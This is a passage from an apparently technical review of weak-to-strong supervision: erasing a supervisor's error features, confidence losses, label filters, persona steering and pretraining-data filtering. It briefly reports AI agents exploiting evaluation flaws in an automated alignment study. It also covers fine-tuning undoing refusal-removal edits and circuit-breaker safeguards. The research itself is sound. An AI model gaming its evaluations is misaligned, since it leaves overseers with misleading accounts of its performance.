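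In another experiment, they took the true labels for the language tasks and flipped the same number of them under each of several rules. One rule flipped the labels of the longest prompts, another those of the shortest, and another those of the questions on which a model trained on true labels was least confident. All the resulting sets of labels had the same error rate, but PGR varied enormously between them. With labels from a real weak model, students often generalised well for a while and then learned its errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, they often kept improving until the end of training.

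Prompt length is a useful worst case for one-shot erasure. A student can probably recover it from many places in the network, so deleting one direction that encodes it would only briefly delay its return. A small model's quirks are likely harder for the student to learn. Human mistakes may be closer to the worst case, because pretraining on human writing trains models extensively to predict what people will say.

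### Later measurements of copied and shared errors

Some of a student's agreement with its supervisor's mistakes has nothing to do with the weak labels, because some questions mislead both models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) offer a way to exclude these questions. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a copy of the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was 71.9% accurate. Since the tasks have two possible answers, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%.

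That 28% is a rough measure of the errors that weak labels cause. It may be too high, because two training runs on true labels would also disagree on some questions. But it may be too low for plain fine-tuning, because Goel and colleagues used a loss that reinforces students' own confident predictions. They also found that students reverted towards their original predictions more often on new questions than on training questions. This favours one-shot erasure, because it means part of fine-tuning's effect does not carry over to new inputs.

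Copying can be more severe when the labels are worked solutions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to grade-school maths problems and obtained a PGR of only 7%. Their figures imply that the gap was about 5.6 percentage points, so the student beat its supervisor by about 0.4 points. When they kept only problems that the supervisor answered consistently, PGR rose to 99%, which suggests that wrong answers caused most of the loss. With DeepSeek models, plain training recovered 51% of the gap on the same problems, so the severity depends heavily on the pair of models.

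Goel and colleagues also asked whether one can predict a student's gain before training it. They compared each untrained student with its supervisor using a similarity score,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their mistakes were independent. The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, the correlation shrank to −0.35, so similarity itself accounts for much less than the first figure suggests. They also caution that they have not established cause and effect. A theoretical analysis, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), reaches a compatible result: a student learns fewer of the supervisor's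 misleading group features when the two models encode those features differently.

A high score before training is a reason to doubt one-shot erasure, because a student that already makes the supervisor's mistakes probably already has features for them. Such scores may be rising. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other collections of models. This trend is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger students copied less, because Burns and colleagues widened the gap between student and supervisor, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models of roughly equal ability. If supervisors improve along with students, the mistakes of the two could become more alike.

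Two papers found that different models often make similar errors in narrow areas. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that no one could foresee produces the same error in every forecaster. But the usual correlation for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

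Shared mistakes also make it harder to fit the eraser. Without true labels, one way to look for a supervisor's errors is to compare it with several other supervisors. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors show only how their errors differ from one another, not the error they all share. An eraser fitted to these disagreements would leave that shared error in place.

### When one erasure could last

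The surest way to make one erasure last is to freeze the representation and train only a linear head, because the erased linear information then cannot return however long training continues. The probe results suggest that freezing lowers accuracy by about ten points, even before erasure removes anything. With true labels, a linear head on the pretrained model reached 72%, while full fine-tuning reached 82%.

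Erasing after fine-tuning might recover part of this loss. One could fine-tune the student on weak labels, freeze it, erase the residual error and train a new linear head. Burns and colleagues propose a similar sequence without the erasure, because fine-tuning makes the student's representation of the truth more linear. The limit would then be nearer to 78%, less whatever part of the truth the eraser removes. That part could be large if fine-tuning has also strengthened the error feature and entangled it with the truth. This is still a single erasure, but it comes after most of the training, so it no longer relies on the student learning the task before it relearns the mistakes.

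If the student's layers keep training after a single erasure, the erasure is most likely to work when the student already knows most of the task, the supervisor's errors follow an intricate pattern, and training stops early. Part of the trusted sample for fitting the eraser could be used to decide when to stop. But a student with nothing erased could use the sample in the same way, and on language tasks early stopping alone raised PGR by up to 15 points. One-shot erasure therefore has to improve on an early-stopped student with nothing erased, rather than on one that trains to the end.

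One-shot erasure also has to find the error feature on the first attempt, in every form that the student could use. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains neural networks on internal activations to judge which weak labels are correct. Insofar as a student's own activations allow such judgements, they contain the kind of flag that linear erasure can miss, and the student could start using it at the first training step without relearning anything. One-shot erasure is therefore most promising against a small model's idiosyncratic errors and least promising against human misconceptions that the student already knows from pretraining.

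## The case for erasing throughout training

Training on weak labels rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's errors at every step, so the student can relearn the error feature after a single erasure. Keeping the student's weight on that feature near zero therefore requires intervening throughout training.

A similar steady pressure appears in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on number sequences from a teacher that was prompted to have a trait. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the students' activations shifted further and further along the teacher's direction for that trait. When the teacher had a neutral prompt, alignment with that direction stayed near 0.1. This is only an analogy for weak labels, because the data carried a trait rather than mistakes.

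There are five main ways to keep up the counter-pressure.

| Procedure | What changes during training | Do gradients pass through it? | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed eraser left in place | Nothing | Yes, to the layers below | Zero covariance with r until the representation changes | One fit |
| Eraser refitted every k steps | The map, at intervals | Through the map, and optionally through the fit | Zero covariance on the fitting sample at each refit | One pass over the sample per refit |
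| Eraser refitted at every step | The map, from running averages | As above | Approximately zero covariance, with a lag | A covariance matrix for each erased layer |
| Concept scrubbing | One map per layer, if repeated | Optional, as above | Zero covariance at every layer when fitted | A layer-by-layer pass per refit |
| Adversary trained alongside | The adversary's weights | Yes, with the sign reversed | None | A second network and less stable training |

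### A fixed eraser left in place

A fixed eraser removes only the directions chosen at the start, so trainable layers below it can bring the error feature back in other directions, as in the two-dimensional example.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used projection to remove the direction behind refusing certain requests from the weights, then fine-tuned every weight on ordinary instruction data. According to *MidSteer* (2026), this kind of projection is the same as LEACE when the representation has zero mean and uncorrelated components of equal variance.

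Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, and all of it in one model, although only about 0.1% of the training examples displayed the removed behaviour. Across all their runs, which included a second behaviour, training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the edit was still in place even though its effect on behaviour was mostly gone. Reinforcement learning, which worked against the edit less directly, undid only 2% of the effect. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this difference does not show that one method is gentler.

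Weak labels could create more pressure than this to relearn an erased feature, because a supervisor with a 20% error rate gives the student far more examples to learn from. But the chat models had already learned to refuse, while a student may have to learn a supervisor's quirks from scratch.

### Refitting the eraser every k steps

A refitted eraser follows the representation as it changes. The procedure needs a trusted sample, as one-shot erasure does, and repeats four steps:

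1. Run the current student on the trusted sample and record the representation X just before the eraser.
2. Compute the mean of X, its covariance matrix and Cov(X, r), and calculate the LEACE map from them.
3. Replace the old map with the new one.
4. Train on weak labels for k steps, with the map held constant.

After training ends, the first three steps should run once more so that the final student has an up-to-date eraser. X should also be recorded before the eraser is applied. Otherwise, each new map would act on the output of the previous one and every refit could delete another dimension. After 1,000 refits, a representation with 4,096 dimensions could lose almost a quarter of them.

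The two-feature example shows how short the interval has to be. With b = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and |Pᵀa|² = 1, the weight on the error feature climbs from zero after each refit according to

w_s = b(1 − e^(−λk)),

where k is now the interval in units of training time. An interval of 1 lets w_s reach about 0.05, and an interval of 10 lets it reach about 0.32. Once the student has learned the truth, its squared error just before the next refit is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.010 in the second. The PGR is then 0.99 or 0.60. To stay below the lowest error that early stopping achieves, 0.003, the interval has to be shorter than about 4.

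A feature that the student learns faster needs more frequent refits. With λ = 1 and b = 0.158, a refit interval of 1 does as much damage as an interval of 10 did before.

In this example, refitting the eraser at the end removes the leaked feature, however long the interval between refits was. This may not hold for a deep student, because its later layers train on the leaked feature between refits and may store it in a form that a linear eraser cannot remove.

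The extra computation can be modest. Suppose the trusted sample has 2,000 examples, the student trains on batches of 32, and a training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass. Refitting every 100 steps then adds about 21% to the computation, and refitting every 1,000 steps adds about 2%.

The trusted examples should stay out of the weak-label training set. A student that has memorised weak labels for these examples may represent the examples differently from new inputs. An eraser fitted to them would then suit the wrong distribution.

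### Refitting at every step

To refit at every step, the training program updates running averages of the three statistics with each batch. *LEACE* needs only means and covariances, so the program doesn't have to store activations. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

The averages mix current representations with older ones, so the eraser always lags a little behind the student. Averaging over a shorter window reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. The noise is worst in Cov(X, r), because each batch can include only a few trusted examples. A noisy estimate leaves some of the error feature in place, and training on the weak labels pushes later layers to amplify whatever remains.

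### Passing gradients through the fit

Both refitting procedures can treat each new map as a constant, or they can let gradients flow through the calculation that produced it. The choice matters even in a linear student. Take the two-dimensional encoder X = u·t + v·s again, with t in the first coordinate, s in the second and a fixed head that reads the first. Refit LEACE continuously, and treat the map P as a constant when computing gradients. The student's weight on s stays at zero, so the error b·s never leaves the loss, and v keeps moving:

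dv/dτ = λb·Pᵀa.

Since Pv = 0, this movement is always at right angles to v, so the length of v stays at 1. Its first coordinate grows at the constant rate λb = 0.05, because P leaves u unchanged. The solution is

v = (0.05τ, √(1 − (0.05τ)²)).

The student's outputs are perfect until τ = 20, when v points in the same direction as u. The encoder then outputs only the sum t + s, so an eraser can't remove s without also removing the truth, t.

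If gradients also pass through the fit, the problem disappears. The output after erasure is aᵀu·t whatever v is, so the gradient for v is zero and s stays in its own coordinate. Real students have many more dimensions, and other parts of training also move their representations, so the time of 20 has no practical meaning. But the example shows why low error during training is not enough evidence that an eraser is working safely.

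In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) used gradients through an eraser to separate a task from an unwanted concept. They measured how much harder the task became to predict after a differentiable version of LEACE had removed the concept. They then trained a transformation of the representation to reduce this added difficulty, refitting the predictors as the transformation changed.

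One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. With ordinary LEACE aimed at the unwanted concept, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was only 13.7%. Applying the separating transformation first raised it to 74.5%. The gain was smaller on short biographies, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.5% to 81.6%. The underlying models were frozen and the labels were those of the task, so nothing in training favored a transformation that brought the concept back.

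Letting gradients pass through the eraser's fit is also risky with weak labels, because the student could reduce its loss by changing that fit. For instance, if the trusted sample is small, the student might learn to suppress the error feature on those examples while still using it on others. Fresh trusted examples would reveal this, but they require more true labels.

### Erasing at every layer

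If an eraser is applied at only one layer, the student can still compute the error feature again at a later layer. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) introduced concept scrubbing, which therefore erases at every layer. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, and passes the edited activations to the second layer. It then fits and applies a new eraser there, and continues this way to the last layer.

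Erasers fitted separately on the clean model can miss a feature that a later layer rebuilds. Suppose the first layer holds features p, q and s, where p and q are each +1 or −1 at random and s is their product. The second layer computes h = s − p·q, which is always zero in the clean model, so an eraser fitted there finds nothing to remove. Erasing s from the first layer leaves p and q in place, because neither covaries with s, and the second layer then outputs h = −p·q = −s. The feature is back in linear form, and the second layer's eraser does not remove it. Scrubbing would have removed h, because it fits the second eraser after applying the first.

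Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method described in *Null It Out* (2020), is too destructive to use in this way. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. In one test, Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions in the same test. Applying INLP at many layers reduces a language model's output to gibberish, because each application also destroys useful information.

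Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They used about 4.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) to fit the erasers and as many again for evaluation. As controls, they used a random erasure of the same size and an earlier eraser, SAL, that does not adjust for correlations between features. The table gives results for four of the models in bits needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for predictions from token frequencies alone.

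| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing even made Pythia 12B worse than a predictor that ignores context, while random erasure did almost no harm, so the models depended heavily on what scrubbing removed. The residual error r is a single number, so it takes up fewer dimensions than parts of speech and scrubbing it should do less damage. But a supervisor-error feature such as "this question is hard" may also be useful for the task.

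These experiments measured how much scrubbing harms a finished network. They involved no further training, so they don't show whether a student could repair the damage or would restore the erased information. Belrose and colleagues proposed scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning as a next step.

Scrubbing also takes more resources to refit than any other eraser. Storing the activations between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments, and if they are recomputed instead, compute grows with the square of the number of layers. A trusted sample for weak-to-strong training would be much smaller than 4.2 million tokens, which would reduce both storage and compute. If every layer keeps running averages of its statistics during ordinary training passes, with the earlier erasers switched on, the fit is approximately sequential and needs no separate pass.

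### Training against an adversary

Linear erasers leave nonlinear information behind, and an adversary can target some of it. The adversary is a second network that learns to predict r from the student's representation. After each adversary update, or every few, the student trains to fit the weak labels and to make r harder for the adversary to predict. A common method is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the student.

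A network that hides a feature from one adversary may still reveal it to a different or better-trained one. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) give an example from image transmission in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. Their networks encode photographs of faces so that a receiver can tell whether the person is smiling but not the person's sex. A newly trained attacker identified the sex correctly for 56.9% of images from an unprotected network and 70.6% of images from a network trained with gradient reversal. The adversarial training had therefore made the information easier to read.

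When the student trains on weak labels, the adversary would have to train on the trusted sample, which it can memorise if the sample is small. Its predictions would then fail on new inputs, and the student would learn to defeat an adversary that had learned nothing that generalises.

### Erasing during training or afterwards

Eid and colleagues directly compared repeated erasure with erasure at the end, using the same image networks. For repeated erasure, they refitted LEACE every five passes through the data, with one eraser for smiling faces and another for non-smiling faces. For erasure at the end, they fitted LEACE once to a finished network. They also tested a second set of photographs, in which the task was to recognise a person's gender while hiding race.

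| Test | Erased during training | Erased afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at recognising smiles | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Linear prediction of sex | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Accuracy at recognising gender | 75.6% | 52.7% |

Erasing during training preserved far more task performance, while erasing afterwards removed slightly more of the linear information about sex. Both methods hid sex well, given that an attacker who knew only whether each face was smiling could guess it correctly 58.0% of the time.

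The accuracy gap is large enough to treat with caution, because erasing a two-valued attribute removes only one of the 128 dimensions, and removing gender from BERT's representations lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The gap may have arisen because the task classifier had time to adapt when the eraser was present during training. If the classifier in the other arm could not adapt, retraining it after a single late erasure might close much of the gap.

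It is also unclear whether repeated erasure hid the attribute. When Eid and colleagues switched off LEACE and every other privacy measure but kept the narrow channel through which the network passes information, the nonlinear attacker's accuracy was 55.3%, the same as against the full system. A network gains little from encoding sex when it learns to recognise smiles, whereas weak labels directly reward a student for encoding the supervisor's errors. The experiment shows that a network can learn a task while an eraser is regularly refitted, but the network was under much less pressure to encode what was erased than a student would be.

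### Removing the eraser at deployment

A student may encode the error feature strongly even if an eraser has suppressed that feature throughout training. In the two-dimensional example with a continuously refitted map and no gradient through the fit, the first coordinate of v is 0.05τ. The head reads this coordinate, so it is also the weight that s acquires if the eraser is removed. Removing the eraser after 10 units of training gives s a weight of 0.5, as in the weak labels, and makes the student exactly as inaccurate as its supervisor. After 20 units, the weight is 1 and the squared error is 0.1, four times the supervisor's.

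The student overshoots because the eraser kept the student's error on the weak labels from shrinking, so the encoder kept adding to s without any visible effect. When gradients flow through the fit, v does not move, and removing the eraser does no harm in this example. However, a pretrained head that already used s would use it again once the eraser was removed, because training would not have reduced its reliance on s.

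The safest course is therefore to deploy the eraser as part of the student. This adds little computation, since the eraser is one matrix multiplication and a bias, and the next linear layer can often absorb it. The eraser still needs to be checked on deployment inputs, which may differ from those used to fit it.

Preventative steering temporarily adds a direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without learning the trait itself. Removing the direction afterwards should leave a model without the trait. Directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, are called persona vectors.

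The linear example shows why adding a feature can work where deleting it fails. If training adds b·s to the student's output, the weak labels contain no error that the student still has to explain, and its own weight on s changes at the rate

dw_s/dτ = λ(b − b − w_s) = −λw_s.

Any weight left over from pretraining decays to zero, and removing the added term leaves only the truth. But the added term has to vary with s across examples. A persona vector is the same for every example, so in a linear student it can only replace a constant bias. The residual errors in the balanced task vary in sign and average zero, so a constant vector cannot replace them. Adding the exact error would require the true label of every training example.

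In practice, preventative steering removes only part of a trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (invented claims). Without steering, this raised the models' scores for these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering reduced sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, but hallucination only to 70–95%.

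Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models while they generated answers, which brought nearly all trait scores below 6%. These models had not trained on the harmful data, so the result cannot show whether intervening after training works better. In one case, the subtraction also made the answers much less coherent.

The steering had effects that did not show up in general-knowledge scores. On one benchmark, adding the hallucination vector during training reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector may have counteracted damage from the training data. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied between models and benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run. Repeated erasure could have similar side effects, so a test of it should measure more than task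 accuracy and the size of the residual error.

### Evidence on weak labels

No published experiment appears to have erased information about a supervisor's errors and then continued training the student on that supervisor's labels, although one may exist. Researchers have tried other remedies in this setting. EleutherAI, for example, tested different loss functions, removed suspect labels and replaced labels with a probe's predictions, but did not erase anything from the student.

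The argument for repeated erasure therefore rests on theory and on neighbouring experiments.

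## The case for changing the labels, the loss or the data

Erasing a feature doesn't change the training objective, so an eraser always works against the gradient. The third position is to change the labels, the loss or the data so that training rewards the student less for copying the supervisor's mistakes.

In the two-feature example, erasure resets the student's weight on the error feature, but further training still moves that weight towards b = 0.5. If cleaner labels halved b, the student's final squared error would fall from 0.025 to about 0.006 without an eraser, however long training lasted.

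### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues changed the loss. They added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradict the weak labels. For a question with two possible answers, let f be the student's probability for one of them, f_w the supervisor's probability for the same answer, and f̂ the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

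L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂),

where α is the weight on the new term and CE(f, q) = −q·log f − (1 − q)·log(1 − f) is the cross-entropy. Since cross-entropy is linear in the target q, this equals

L = CE(f, (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂).

The student trains on a blend of the weak label and its own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues raised α, the weight on the student's own answer, from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominated at the start. The final α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers also adjusted the rounding threshold so that half of the answers in each batch rounded to 1. This assumes balanced classes and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

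Gradient descent pushes the student's log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), in proportion to the target minus f. The table shows this push for one question, with α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5. Probabilities are for the correct answer, so a positive push moves the student towards it.

| Case | Student | Weak label | Blended target | Push, plain loss | Push, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor is wrong | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.825 | −0.5 | +0.025 |
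| Only the supervisor is wrong, and it is confident | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.775 | −0.7 | −0.025 |
| Only the student is wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.225 | +0.6 | −0.075 |
| Both are wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

In the first case, the plain loss pushes the student strongly towards the supervisor's mistake, while the confidence loss pushes it slightly away. In the second, the push towards the mistake is 28 times weaker than before, and it stops at 0.775, where the student still gives the right answer. But the confidence loss protects the student's own mistakes in the same way and strengthens mistakes the two models share.

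Rounding is essential because without it the student would learn more slowly but still end up at the weak label. If the blend used the student's unrounded probability of 0.8 as a fixed target, the push in the first case would be −0.125, a quarter of the plain push, and every other push would shrink by the same factor.

### Results with the GPT-4 family

With plain training, the largest student (GPT-4) recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap on language tasks when trained on labels from the smallest supervisor (a GPT-2-level model). With the confidence loss, it typically recovered nearly 80%.

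The confidence loss also reduced overfitting to weak labels. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by 15 percentage points with plain training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Students trained with this loss also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on.

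These gains depended on the task and the size of the gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues had more success with bootstrapping, in which each student labels the data for a slightly larger one. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. On that task, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

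The confidence loss had almost no benefit when the supervisor's mistakes were very easy to copy. When each prompt stated the weak label, average PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 for the same loss on the unaltered tasks. The student probably learns to copy while α, the weight on the confidence term, is still small. Its own rounded answer then matches the weak label, so the confidence term reinforces the copying. The loss therefore protects knowledge that the student already uses, but cannot restore it once the student has switched to imitation.

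### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI also tested the confidence loss on its smaller pair of open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not significant in a paired t-test (p = 0.135) or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.079). If the choice of loss made no difference, the confidence loss would still win on at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. Both tests also depend on the size of each difference, so their weaker results suggest that cross-entropy won by relatively large margins on some of the other five datasets.

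The replication is consistent with the GPT-4 results. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall among those in the original experiments and found that the loss had made little difference in that range either. It cautioned that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

EleutherAI also tried two other losses. One penalised uncertain predictions without rounding them, and the other excluded examples the student was already confident about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

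It then changed the labels through "strong-to-strong" training, in which the finished student relabelled its own training set and a fresh copy of the pretrained model trained on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would do no worse than the first student, and it might overfit less. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.

EleutherAI trained simple classifiers to predict the weak labels from Llama's middle-layer activations. It then either relabelled the examples with the classifiers' predictions or filtered out the roughly 10% of examples where the predictions and the weak labels disagreed most. Both methods performed poorly compared with plain training, although they helped on some datasets.

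One possible reason is that a classifier trained on weak labels also learns the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so it agrees with them and the filter keeps them. It disagrees most with labels it cannot predict, including the random mistakes that plain training already averages out. EleutherAI suggested another reason, that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Both explanations could be true, but only the first leaves room for a better filter to help.

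### Filters that learn from true labels

The networks in *Trust Functions* can filter weak labels by using the supervisor's activations to score them. The student then trains only on the labels that score highest. The networks are trained on true labels, but these come from a related dataset rather than the student's task.

In one test, the researchers trained the filter on a general-knowledge benchmark and applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor was OLMo2-1B and the student was OLMo2-13B.

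| OLMo2-13B trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels on which the supervisor was most confident | 75.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by the filter | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

The filter closed 96% of the gap between the student before fine-tuning and the student trained on true labels, while randomly chosen weak labels closed 12%. The paper calls this measure "recovery". PGR instead measures the gap from the supervisor's accuracy, which was 43.1%, so the PGRs are 0.99 and 0.83. PGR makes the filter look less important because the student was already far better than its supervisor before fine-tuning.

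Selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence helped very little here. Burns and colleagues had similar results when they kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, 5 to 20% of each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70 to 80%.

The trust filter removes mistakes and also changes which examples the student trains on. In chess, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered weak labels, but 39.9% after training on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. It solved 43.6% after training on true labels for the puzzles the filter kept, so the choice of puzzles accounts for most of the advantage over ordinary true-label training. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but training this student on unfiltered puzzles of matching difficulty did not help.

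A preference for easy examples could be a problem when the hard ones matter most. Burns and colleagues found that training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles did not make them better at hard ones. The trust filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It did not always close the gap with true labels, either. The largest OLMo2 student reached 41.5% on chess when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on true ones.

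### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have adjusted how much the student relies on each label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an adaptive confidence loss, which changes the balance between the weak labels and the student's own answers during training, and several methods that combine supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses a loss that combines two forms of cross-entropy according to the supervisor's confidence, measured as

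confidence = 1 − H(y)/log K,

where H(y) is the entropy of the supervisor's probabilities over K answers. With two answers, a label of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.03 and a label of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.71. A supervisor that is confidently wrong still scores highly, so this measure offers little protection against a firm misconception.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week tuning four of the most promising earlier methods. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor on chat data, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude-based AI agents then experimented for five more days and reached 0.97.

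That result shows that much better training methods may exist for a particular pair of models and a particular dataset, but it is weak evidence of how widely they apply. Anthropic reported in a technical account that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the evaluation in ways it had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

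### Filtering pretraining data

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models provides a more durable example of changing the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those for a shorter final stage.

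The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models given existing safeguards after pretraining. For comparison, the chess students in Burns and colleagues' experiments trained for about 7,800 steps.

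One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is much like erasure. It trains small additions to the network that redirect its activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all linearly encoded information about that text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the model was fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models showed no increase in the unwanted knowledge after the same training. This supports the third position's general claim that controlling what a model learns from is more durable than editing what it has learned.

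The parallel with weak labels is imperfect because pretraining filters remove the knowledge from the start, while weak labels supply the errors again in every batch. The fine-tuning attack also supplied what the filter had removed, but detailed biological facts are hard to learn from scratch. A supervisor's mistakes may depend on something as simple as prompt length, which no filter could keep a language model from learning.

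O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Common human misconceptions probably resemble those tendencies, because they appear throughout human writing. Models trained on filtered data could also still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. Similarly, a student could use a cue to the supervisor's mistakes that appears in its input, no matter what was filtered out of its pretraining data.

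The closest equivalent of Deep Ignorance in weak-to-strong training is to filter the weak labels. Training would no longer reward the student for copying the mistakes that were filtered out, but filtering would require a reliable way to recognise mistakes.

### The reply from supporters of erasure

The confidence loss has a practical advantage over erasure because it doesn't require estimating the supervisor's residual error or finding the directions that predict it. Supporters of erasure can reply that the loss instead relies on the student's confident predictions being correct.

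When student and supervisor disagree, the loss favours the student's answer, which helps only if the student is right more often than not in those cases. When both make the same mistake, the loss makes the student more confident in it, and in the table the push towards that mistake grows from 0.1 to 0.25. Human misconceptions that a student has learned from pretraining are mistakes of this kind. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem could grow.

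An eraser can address a mistake that the student and the weak supervisor share, because the residual error is measured by comparing the weak labels with the truth rather than with the student's predictions. The eraser needs a trusted sample, whereas the confidence loss uses no true labels during training. However, Burns and colleagues checked their results against true labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Someone without any true labels could not tell whether the loss was correcting the supervisor's errors or reinforcing the student's.

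Trust filters need true labels, as erasure does. Unlike erasure, they don't have to find every form in which the student could represent an error, but they miss any mistake that the supervisor's activations don't reveal, and they discard data.

The two approaches can also work together. In the two-feature example, the eraser had to be refitted at intervals shorter than about 4 to match the best early-stopped student. If filtering halved b, the interval could be about 12, because the error feature would return less strongly between refits.

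## Whether erased information is restored or learned anew

An erased feature can return in two ways. The student may still encode the feature somewhere, so that a little training brings it back into use. Or the encoding may be gone, and the student has to learn the feature from the weak labels at the same speed as any other new feature. Erasing once before fine-tuning is much more likely to work in the second case, because training may end before the student has learned the feature. In the first case, the feature will probably return unless someone keeps erasing it or changes what training rewards.

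Most of the evidence comes from unlearning research, which tries to make trained models lose particular facts or skills. In *SoK*, a survey of this research, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress its expression. They also point to growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it. Relearning experiments test this by training the edited model further and measuring how much of the lost knowledge returns, and how quickly.

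### Why an intact encoding returns faster

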